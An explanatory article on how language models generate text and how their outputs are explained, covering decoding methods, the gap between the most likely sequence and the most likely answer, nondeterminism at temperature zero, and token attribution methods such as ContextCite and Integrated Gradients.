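# Explaining an AI model's most likely sequence of predictions

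## What does it mean to explain a most likely prediction sequence?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each item that could come next. It writes by predicting an item, adding it to the text, and repeating this until the output is complete. Planning systems, which choose actions instead of words, build their behaviour one action at a time in much the same way. Explaining a most likely prediction sequence means describing how such a system arrives, prediction by prediction, at the output it is most likely to give. This task belongs to interpretability, also called explainability, and is difficult partly because people mean quite different things by "explanation".

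A toy example shows the difficulty. A user asks, "Pens cost 2 pounds for three; what do twelve cost?" The model writes "12 / 3 = 4", then "4 x 2 = 8", and finally answers 8 pounds. Why did the model answer 8?

### How a model gets from a prompt to a text

A model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Words and Tokens* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives two reasons against using whole words as the unit. Chinese, Japanese and Thai are written without spaces between words, so it is unclear where one word stops. New words also keep turning up as a collection of text grows, so no fixed vocabulary could hold them all. Pieces of words can be combined into words that were not in the model's training data.

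To predict one token, the network performs a forward pass. It converts the text so far into lists of numbers, runs these through its layers, and produces a score (a "logit") for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the text "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" get scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. One of the four words is then added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text.

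Write x for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens that the model generates. The probability of the whole output y is then a product with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_(T−1))

The same rule applies to larger units. Here, a trace is the full text a model generates for one prompt, including its written reasoning and final answer, and a step is one unit of that text, usually a sentence or a paragraph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the first step, "12 / 3 = 4", 0.9 to "4 x 2 = 8" given the first step, and 0.95 to "8 pounds" given the first two. The probability of the whole trace is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.51.

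The probability of a real trace is a product of thousands of factors, which soon becomes too small to handle, so researchers take logarithms to turn the product into a sum. For the pens, the sum is −0.51 − 0.11 − 0.05 = −0.67. A token's log probability is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, and negative otherwise. As *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, a single forward pass over an existing text yields the log probabilities of all its tokens. Generating the same text requires predicting its tokens one at a time. Scoring a trace is therefore far faster than producing one, which partly explains why so many explanation methods work by scoring.

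In the formula, the "4" that closes the first step is an output when the model generates it and then an input to everything that follows. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives this as the reason explanation is harder here than for a classifier, a model that sorts an input into one of several categories. A classifier has one output, and all its inputs come from outside the model. In generated text, the causes of a late token include the model's own earlier tokens, so a request to explain "the output" is ambiguous.

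### How a program picks the tokens

The network outputs probabilities for the next token, and a program uses these probabilities to pick a token according to a rule called the decoding method. Different decoding methods can produce different texts from the same network.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position, and the resulting sequence is the greedy output. The same model and context always give the same greedy output. Jurafsky and Martin add that this output tends to be generic and often repetitive. It is not guaranteed to be the mode, which is the complete sequence to which the model gives the highest probability. It is also not guaranteed to end in the most likely answer, which is the final answer with the highest total probability, summed over all traces that end in it.

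Comparing every possible sequence to find the most likely one is usually impractical. *Beam Search*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and outputs of ten tokens, both small by current standards. Exhaustive search would have to compare 10⁴⁰ sequences, while greedy decoding looks at 100,000 candidates. Beam search falls between the two. It keeps a fixed number k of partial sequences, extends each by every possible token, and retains the k highest-scoring results for the next round; with k = 1 it is greedy decoding. Each further token adds a negative term to the log probability, which puts longer candidates at a disadvantage, so the total is usually divided by a power of the length before the final choice. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, reports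 that beam search does well on tasks such as translation but that practitioners increasingly use sampling.

Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Each odd token is improbable, but there are so many that sampling picks one fairly often. A setting called temperature, which divides all the scores before softmax, controls how often this happens. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Many systems also apply a "top-p" cut-off, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together make up, for example, 95% of the probability.

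Each randomly drawn token becomes part of the input to the next prediction, a loop that *N-GRPO* (2026) describes formally, so one unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the text. Two runs on the pens question may well differ in their steps. The user sees one sampled sequence, which is not necessarily the most probable one.

### Models that write out their reasoning

The two lines of arithmetic before "8 pounds" are a chain of thought, which is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes how this began as a prompting technique and became a training method. In 2022, researchers showed that prompting large models to work step by step improved their results on a range of reasoning tasks. That same year, a method called STaR had a model generate many reasoning traces, kept those that reached the correct answer, and trained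 the model further on them. Present-day reasoning models extend the idea with reinforcement learning on a much larger scale. The model generates long traces, and training rewards those that end in success.

Rewarding a model for right answers favours steps that help it reach them, but does not directly check whether those steps describe what the network computed. The steps may still describe the computation accurately, but that has to be tested.

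Real traces are also much longer than two lines. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model whose responses to hard mathematics problems averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. They chose the sentence as a practical unit of analysis, arguing that single tokens are too small to carry a thought and that a paragraph is more likely to combine several reasoning steps. Some of the sentences they studied are calculations, while others are plans or revisions of an earlier conclusion ("Wait…"). The pens trace contains only calculations.

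### What "why 8?" can mean

The user might want to know which words of the prompt mattered. "For three" clearly mattered, because without it each pen would cost 2 pounds and the answer would be 24. The word "pens" hardly mattered, since pencils would give the same sum. An attribution is a score for how much one part of the input, or of the earlier text, contributed to an output.

The question may instead be about the earlier steps. The final "8" repeats the "8" at the end of "4 x 2 = 8", so a method that spreads its scores over the whole preceding text could give most of the credit to that line. That result would be correct but useless to somebody asking about the prompt. Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help to predict "noir" because an adjective is likely to follow them, but the meaning of "noir" comes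 from "black" in the prompt.

Another question is which steps would have changed the answer if they had gone differently. This resembles the question about earlier steps but can have the opposite answer. If the model had not written "12 / 3 = 4", it might have worked out that one pen costs two thirds of a pound, multiplied by twelve, and still arrived at 8. In that case, omitting the step would have left the answer unchanged, even though the answer relies on it in the trace as written. If the model had instead written "12 / 3 = 3", the answer would have been 6 unless a later step corrected the mistake.

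Finally, the user may be asking what the network computed. Its layers may have carried out the division and the multiplication as the text describes, or they may have matched the question to a similar one in the training data and had 8 available from the start. The trace could be exactly the same in both cases, but in the second, the two lines would have played little or no part in producing the answer.

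### One trace, many traces, or the network

These questions concern three different objects. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) separates them as levels at which one can look for causes: a single given trace, the distribution of traces the model could have produced, and the model's internal computation.

Wei and colleagues study a single trace. They remove one unit at a time, from the prompt or from the steps, and measure how much less probable the later units become. For example, deleting "12 / 3 = 4" would presumably make "4 x 2 = 8" harder to predict, because the trace would no longer show where the 4 came from. The method generates no new text, and the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of units.

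Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is an inadequate basis for claims about causes, because it is only one sample from the model's distribution over possible traces. They can't write out that distribution in full, so they estimate the relevant part by resampling. They cut the trace at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and compare the answers from these continuations, called rollouts. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) applies the idea at selected points along a trace to estimate how probable each final answer has become. The paper reports that traces with the same final answer can differ substantially in how these probabilities changed. For example, checking only the answer would not distinguish a trace that favoured 8 throughout from one that leaned towards 24 until its last line and then answered 8.

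The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wei and colleagues defend their narrower focus by arguing that a user wants to know about the steps of a specific text, and that this focus takes less computation. That is reasonable for questions about the prompt and the earlier steps, but explaining what would have happened otherwise requires other traces for comparison.

Mechanistic interpretability has traditionally looked inside the network to work out how its parts produce its output, often within a single forward pass. Bogdan and colleagues consider this approach too fine-grained for models that take their own output as input, and Macar and colleagues contrast the deterministic path through one pass with the random course of a long trace. The contrast is real, but each pass within a trace is still deterministic, and chance enters between passes, when the program draws a token. Even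 a good account of one pass therefore covers only one of the thousands of passes in a long trace.

### Faithful, plausible, and for whom

Whatever is being explained, an explanation can be faithful, plausible, or both. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction, which the field still uses. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. For example, "The model divided twelve by three and doubled the result" is highly plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network in fact recalled the answer from a similar exercise.

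Jacovi and Goldberg worry that people mistake convincing explanations for correct ones. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes reflects the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Asking people to rate explanations does not help, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

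They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. Every explanation simplifies, so someone will always find an input on which it fails. An explanation should therefore be judged by whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view and also requires that any check be able to refute the explanation it tests.

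How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on who is asking. The user with the pens mostly wants to know whether 8 is right, and can check two lines of arithmetic without caring what the network did. A patient has more at stake. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) recommends everyday language and analogies for patients, and *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists informed consent and fairness among the reasons end users need explanations. A simply worded explanation supports informed consent and fairness only if it describes the system accurately.

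A developer wants to know what to repair, and a wrong account of the cause leads to the wrong repair. Nguyen gives the example of a summary that contains an invented fact. The developer should look at the decoding if the fact grew out of the model's own preceding words, and at the source document if a passage there triggered it. Attributions to single tokens, comparisons with altered inputs and tools for inspecting the layers can all help the developer, but hardly any of this would mean much to the patient.

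Auditors and regulators need records that others can verify. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* mentions logs of the model's inputs and evidence that its decisions meet legal standards such as the EU's AI Act. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this formality can conflict with the simplicity end users look for and the efficiency developers want. Auditors also have the strongest reason to look beyond a single trace. One well-reasoned rejection is weak evidence that a hiring system treats applicants alike, because the system might have accepted the same applicant on the next run or rejected a different one on other grounds.

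## Is the most likely sequence the right thing to explain?

The greedy output, the mode and the most likely answer can all differ, even in a tiny model. Suppose a model writes only two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A, the model writes a1 (probability 0.4), a2 (0.3) or a3 (0.3). After B, it writes b1 (0.9) or b2 (0.1). The final answer is 10 if the second token is a1, 15 if it is b1, and 12 otherwise.

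| Path | Probability | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, a1 | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 10 |
| A, a2 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 12 |
| A, a3 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 12 |
| B, b1 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 15 |
| B, b2 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 12 |

Greedy decoding takes A, then a1, and gives the answer 10. The mode, or most likely sequence, goes through b1 and gives 15. The most likely answer is 12, with a total probability of 0.40, although no single path to it has a probability above 0.18.

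Each of these results needs its own explanation. The greedy result, 10, depends on A being the more likely first token. The 15 starts with B, the less likely first token, and is the mode only because the model gives one continuation such a high probability after B. Three paths lead to 12, and they don't all start with the same token, so describing any one of them leaves out most of the reason 12 is likely.

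### A case with an exact solution

For some simpler models, such as hidden Markov models, an efficient algorithm finds the most probable path exactly. A hidden Markov model describes a chain of hidden states, each of which depends only on the one before it and produces a signal that an observer can see. In a standard example, a doctor wants to know whether a patient was healthy or had a fever on each of three days, but has only the patient's reports of feeling "normal", "cold" and "dizzy".

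The doctor's model has these probabilities:

- The patient starts out healthy with probability 0.6 and feverish with probability 0.4.
- A healthy patient stays healthy the next day with probability 0.7, and a feverish one stays feverish with probability 0.6.
- A healthy patient reports feeling normal, cold or dizzy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. For a feverish patient, these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

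The Viterbi algorithm, which Andrew Viterbi proposed in 1967 for decoding noisy digital signals, works through the days in order. On day one, "healthy" scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and "fever" scores 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. A patient who is healthy on day two was either healthy the day before (0.30 × 0.7 = 0.21) or feverish (0.04 × 0.4 = 0.016). The algorithm keeps only the larger number, multiplies it by the 0.4 chance that a healthy patient feels cold, and stores the result, 0.084, with a note that it came from "healthy". The same procedure gives 0.027 for "fever". On day three, "healthy" scores 0.00588 and "fever" scores 0.01512. The algorithm picks the higher score and follows its notes backwards to recover the sequence healthy, healthy, fever.

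Discarding the smaller number at each stage is safe because tomorrow's state depends only on today's. Two histories that both end in "healthy on day two" can continue in the same ways with the same probabilities, so the less probable one can never overtake the other. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of days times the square of the number of states, while the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of days.

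Even here, the most likely history is probably not the patient's real one. The eight possible histories have a combined probability of 0.03628 with these three reports, and the most likely one accounts for about 42% of that, leaving about 58% for the other seven.

The doctor could also ask for the most probable state on each day separately. This method adds up the probabilities of all the histories that pass through a state on that day, whereas the Viterbi algorithm compares complete histories. The two methods agree for this patient but can disagree. In the tree above, the most probable first token is A (0.6), and the most probable second token, when the first is unknown, is b1 (0.36). But b1 only follows B, so the individually most probable tokens form a sequence that the model can't produce.

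Bayesian networks extend the idea from chains to graphs in which each variable depends on a few others. In these networks, the most probable explanation is the most probable assignment of values to the unobserved variables, given the observations. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, also mention the name "maximum a posteriori", or MAP, though texts differ on which version of the problem gets which name. Researchers who study text generation call the search for the mode "MAP decoding".

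The word "explanation" fits the doctor's problem because the hidden states are the supposed causes of the symptoms. It fits a language model less well because the tokens in a trace are visible, and the most probable sequence of them is an output that still needs explaining.

### The mode of a neural model

The Viterbi shortcut fails for language models. Boyd and colleagues point out that a neural model's prediction depends on the entire preceding text, so two partial texts ending in the same word can continue quite differently, and the search can't discard either. They describe finding the most likely sequence as NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an algorithm that is efficient in every case.

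Exact search is still possible for some models. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used the fact that each extra token can only lower a sequence's probability. Once a partial translation is less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far, the search can drop it and all its continuations. They ran this search on 2,169 sentences with an English-to-German model. For 51.8% of the sentences, the mode was the empty translation, in which the model stops before writing a word. Greedy decoding missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with ten candidates missed it for 57.7%. Beam search still produced better translations than exact search, scoring 30.3 against 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

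An empty output can be more likely than a good translation because a sequence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a model gives a probability of 0.7 to every token of a good 20-token translation, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 is more likely. Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem, since many of the most likely translations that Stahlberg and Byrne then found were still far too short. For a stronger translation model, the most likely output was empty for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that empty modes became much rarer, and in one case almost vanished, when researchers added synthetic training data or dropped label smoothing, a technique that discourages a model from being too certain.

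Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the fault lay mostly in looking at the mode, not in badly broken models. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models for German, Nepali and Sinhala, each paired with English, and checked whether the beam search output appeared among them. On sentences held out from the training collection, it appeared for 54.3 to 92.2% of inputs, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, it appeared for only 4.8 to 8.4% of test sentences from a different domain. The empty translation, when it appeared at all, came up about once in 1,000 samples. The random translations matched the lengths and word statistics of human translations fairly well, and more closely than the beam search outputs did.

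The most probable sequence can be very rare. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but its probability is only about 1 in 38,000. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is far less probable, but there are so many of them that one occurs about 13% of the time. Somebody who studied only the all-heads sequence would conclude that the coin never lands tails.

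### When the mode is worth having

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, partly defended the mode. They fixed the length of the output and searched for the most probable sequence of that length. For a Chinese-English translation model and a model that wrote short stories, these sequences were almost always fluent and relevant, provided that the length allowed a full sentence. For a headline about a bombing in Thailand, the translation model's mode was empty, with a log probability of −7.91. The most probable 12-token output was a good translation, "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60, which makes it about five times less probable than the empty output.

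They also showed that a perfectly trained model can have a terrible mode. For example, a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, while a tiny share of the training data contains one of ten junk texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a junk text becomes the mode once junk's total share exceeds roughly 8 in 10³⁰. For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, that share would have to exceed one third. A bad mode is therefore weak evidence of a bad model, at least when the task allows many good outputs.

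Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, had already found this pattern by comparing translation with grammar correction. An ungrammatical sentence usually has few sensible corrections. The correction model gave its most likely output, the mode, 40% of the total probability on average, and beam search always found the mode once it kept more than ten candidates. For translation, beam search with 500 candidates still missed the mode for more than a fifth of the sentences.

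A reasoning trace plausibly combines both situations. A sum has one right answer, much like a grammar correction, but its working can be written out in many ways. So the most likely answer could be meaningful even when the most likely trace just reflects incidental choices of wording.

There is less evidence on newer models. Yoshida and colleagues found empty modes for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions given to LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from 2023, but for only 16% and 7.7% with two versions trained further to follow instructions. Most of the instructions for which LLaMA-7B had a non-empty mode asked for a fact with a single answer, which again suggests that ambiguity is the cause. Their fixed-length search stopped at 12 tokens because it required so much computation, and 12 tokens is much shorter than a typical reasoning trace.

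*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) tests whether more probable outputs are more often correct, without using exact search. It compares eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using open Qwen and Olmo models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, a model's high-probability outputs tended to be correct more often than its low-probability ones. But changing the decoding settings to get more probable outputs did not reliably raise accuracy, and among several responses to the same question, the more probable ones were not consistently better. The models were small and most of the tests used versions without long written reasoning, so the result may not transfer to the largest systems. Still, it gives no reason to treat the most probable trace as the model's best or most considered one.

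### Voting over traces

If the answer matters more than the wording, one can estimate the most likely answer directly. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many traces for the same question, extracted only the final answer from each, and took a majority vote, a method they called self-consistency. Each answer's share of the votes estimates its total probability.

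In the tree, enough samples would give 12 about 40% of the votes, 15 about 36% and 10 about 24%. But with 40 samples, the number that Wang and colleagues used, 15 would often finish ahead of 12 by chance. It would take roughly 1,900 samples for the expected gap of four percentage points to be twice its standard error. Many real questions have a clearer favourite and need far fewer samples.

The method considerably raised the accuracy of the models of its time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its trace, but this scored only 59.9%. This weighting counts probability twice, because probable traces already appear more often in the sample. In the tree, it would make 15 the winning answer. When they adjusted the probabilities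 for length, the weights became nearly equal and accuracy rose to 74.1%.

A vote estimates the most likely answer under the decoding settings, which may differ from the most likely answer under the model's original probabilities. For PaLM-540B, Wang and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each position. The gains in their experiments held up across different sampling settings, but in principle the settings can change which answer wins. Sampling the tree at a temperature of 0.25 gives the answer 10 about 51% of the votes. Sampling at the normal temperature but from only the two most probable tokens at each position removes a3, and the answer 15 wins with 36%. The network is the same in every case, so an explanation of "the most likely answer" has to include the settings.

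Self-consistency also doesn't explain why the traces agree. It gives only an answer and a level of agreement. The traces behind the winning answer may share a decisive step, or they may have reached it by unrelated routes, as the paths through a2 and b2 do. The vote also needs answers that a program can match, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice questions but not for essays.

### Temperature zero is not always repeatable

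In practice, the same prompt can produce different texts even with greedy decoding (temperature zero), so there may be no single greedy output to explain.

Computers round numbers to a limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which the hardware adds numbers depends partly on how many requests it is processing together. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the resulting differences, often in the last digit, can swap the two top-scoring tokens when their scores are nearly equal, and the texts can then differ from that point on.

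Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one such swap in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, it gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have". They ran four models under 12 combinations of type of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. With the common 16-bit format bfloat16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, and the length of its response to the same problem had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. Models without long reasoning varied much less, but they also wrote much shorter texts, which leaves fewer near-ties. Calculating with 32-bit numbers removed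 nearly all the variation.

Users of an online service have little control over any of this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an argument by researchers at the company Thinking Machines Lab that rounding only partly explains why outputs vary. The calculation can be repeatable for a given batch, but the server puts a request into different batches at different times, depending on what other people are sending. In a small test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the greedy output for one prompt changed from the 58th token onwards when the prompt ran in a batch of eight instead of alone, though the outputs from larger batches matched the output from running it alone. Because the test used only one prompt, it shows that such changes happen but not how often.

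An explanation of a greedy output can therefore fail when two words are nearly tied. It can show why "know" and "have" were both strong candidates, but the model may have written "know" only because of rounding. In that case, nothing in the prompt or the model's reasoning would explain the choice.

### One path or the distribution

The best argument for explaining one path comes from Wei and colleagues, who point out that users ask about the text in front of them. Researchers can also store, score and re-examine a single trace, even if a server would not produce it again. If the text influenced a decision, it needs explaining no matter how improbable it was.

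The case for explaining the distribution is that one sequence can give a false impression of what the model tends to do. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a study of memorised text, reports that LLaMA 1 13B, given the start of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, reproduced the exact continuation with a probability of 0.1431 under a common sampling method, or about once in seven attempts. A test with greedy decoding can only return yes or no, so it would either miss this substantial risk of copying or make copying look certain.

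Rarity alone is a poor reason not to study a single trace, though, because almost every long trace is rare. Eikema and Aziz sampled 1,000 translations per sentence, and all 1,000 were different for about 85% of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences translated into English and for a similar share of the test sentences translated into Sinhala. A better objection is that the other traces may differ in ways the user cares about. Explaining one of a hundred traces is fine if they only word the same calculation differently, but the explanation misses something important if forty of them reach another answer.

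One compromise is to choose a representative path. Eikema and Aziz tested minimum Bayes risk decoding, which samples a set of outputs and selects the one most similar, on average, to the rest. With 30 samples, it scored higher than beam search on a measure of translation quality for the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences (26.0 against 24.3), but lower for German (34.4 against 37.1). If "similar" means only "has the same final answer", the method reduces to the majority vote. Even then, it returns a complete trace that other methods can examine, although the choice among traces with the winning answer is arbitrary.

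For most purposes, it seems reasonable to explain the trace the user received and report how typical its answer is, which requires some form of resampling. Suppose the user in the tree example receives 12 through a2. The path from A to a2 to 12 is the right thing to explain if the user asks how this text led to 12. If the user is deciding whether to rely on the 12, it is more useful to know that 60% of runs would have ended with a different number.

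## Which parts of the prompt and the earlier text does an output depend on?

After a model generates a trace, we can score how much the output depends on each part of the prompt and the earlier text. This requires further passes over the same text, but the model doesn't generate anything new. Some methods delete a part and measure how much less probable the output becomes, while others use derivatives to estimate how sensitive the output is to each token.

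### Deleting parts of the prompt

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one part of the prompt, reruns the model on the same output, and records how far the output's log probability falls. If deleting "for three" from the pens question cuts the probability of "12 / 3 = 4" from 0.6 to 0.006, the log probability falls by about 4.6, which is the deleted phrase's score.

Leave-one-out needs a forward pass for every part it tests, which takes a lot of compute when the prompt contains several news articles. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses fewer passes by deleting many sentences at once. It keeps a random selection of the prompt's sentences, deletes the rest, and computes the probability p of the original response. After a few dozen repetitions, it fits a linear model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) from which sentences were present. Each sentence's score is its weight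 in this model.

A penalty in the fit pushes most of the weights to zero, which is appropriate because a generated statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For one response about the weather in Antarctica, the prompt had 98 sentences, but 32 random deletions were enough for a good fit. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was roughly the sum of the effects of deleting each one. Effects don't always add up this way. If two sentences state the same fact, the model needs only one of them, so deleting both has a much larger effect than that sum.

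Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between sentences that cause a statement and sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but deleting parts of the prompt can still reveal the sentence it misread. If the model relied on its training instead of the prompt, every sentence should score close to zero. They also used the scores to detect text an attacker had planted in the prompt.

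*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out in other ways, such as calculating the scores with a smaller model. The paper reports that the smaller this model is, the less its scores match those of the original model.

An older method works in the opposite direction. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of earlier words from which a model would still predict the same next word, the target. Finding the true minimum is intractable, so they start with no words and repeatedly add the one that most raises the target's probability, until the target becomes the model's top prediction. One of their examples is a news sentence about the Supreme Court turning down, on a Tuesday, a challenge to the constitutionality of the death penalty. GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality".

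Adding or deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 only the word "the", in any position except the first, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". They solved this by training the model further on text with randomly missing words. Strictly speaking, the explanation then describes the retrained model rather than the original.

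*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids gaps in the text by treating the token in question as unknown. It calculates how probable the response would be without that token's information by averaging over the tokens that could have stood in its place. A language model doesn't output this probability directly, so the method constructs it from next-token predictions.

### Integrated Gradients

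A network represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient is the rate at which the output's score changes as each of these numbers changes. It can indicate how important a token is, except where the score has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero even for tokens that matter.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function of one input, x. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though the output would have been 0 if x had been 0.

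Their solution, Integrated Gradients, compares the input x with a baseline x′ that represents missing information. It follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up the gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the score to explain, i is the index of one number in the input, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1. In practice, a program approximates the integral with the gradients at 20 to 300 points. A token's score is the sum of the scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

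The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness requires the credits given to the inputs to add up to the change in the output, but it doesn't determine how to divide the credit. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, which start at 0 and 0 and end at 1 and 3, so the output rises by 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the number that ends at 1, because that number is always the smaller one along the straight path from start to end. The Shapley-Shubik method from economics averages over the orders in which the two numbers could change and gives each of them half the credit. Both methods are complete, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective.

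The scores also depend on the baseline. A black picture is a reasonable baseline for an image, but text has no obvious equivalent, so researchers often use an embedding of zeros or a special token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary language models never learned to treat zeros or padding tokens as missing information.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, handle flat gradients differently. Their score for each token adds a measure of curvature, which can be large where the gradient is zero, to a measure of how much masking the token changes the model's predictions. It then multiplies this sum by the token's share of the attention that reaches the target through the network's layers.

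HETA scored far above its competitors on perturbation tests, for example 10.3 against 2.05 for the next-best method on one dataset with the model GPT-J 6B. Another main test is harder to trust. It uses labels produced by GPT-4o and GPT-5, and subtracts the share of credit given to irrelevant text from the share given to relevant text. Because the shares sum to one, the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. Pramanik and colleagues also acknowledge that the method needs more time and memory and is less efficient on long texts.

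### The Attribution Contract

Two people can apply Integrated Gradients to the same trace and get different results without either making a mistake, because they may be asking different questions. Nguyen therefore proposes that anyone who reports attributions should state an "Attribution Contract" with five elements:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a token's logit or log probability.
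- **What is held fixed:** the parts that the model still reads but that the method does not vary.
- **Target:** the output to explain, which may be one token, a longer span or the whole text.
- **Generation process:** how the model produces its text, for example from left to right.
- **Eligible features:** the parts that can receive credit.

When a model translates "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir", these choices change which words get credit. If the target is "noir" and all the earlier text is eligible, most of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If "Le chien est" is held fixed and only the prompt is eligible, the credit goes mainly to "black". The model still reads the three French words, but Integrated Gradients does not vary them, so their scores are zero. A third option is to explain the whole French sentence from the prompt. The target is then the sum of the log probabilities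 of all the French tokens, so "dog" can get credit for helping to predict "chien".

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of treating credit for the model's own earlier words as an answer to a question about the prompt. If most of the credit for the invented fact in the summary went to the summary's preceding words, a developer might wrongly conclude that the source document had not caused the error.

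To measure the size of the effect, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on a small open model's answers to 120 factual questions. When all the earlier text could receive credit, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% on average, slightly more than the 25% that went to the question. The system prompt, which contains general instructions, received 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens, especially the one that marks the start of the text.

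Holding the generated tokens fixed removed their 29% share and changed the order of importance among the prompt tokens. The rankings with and without this restriction had a correlation of only 0.63, where 1 means the same order, and on average shared just over half of their top five tokens.

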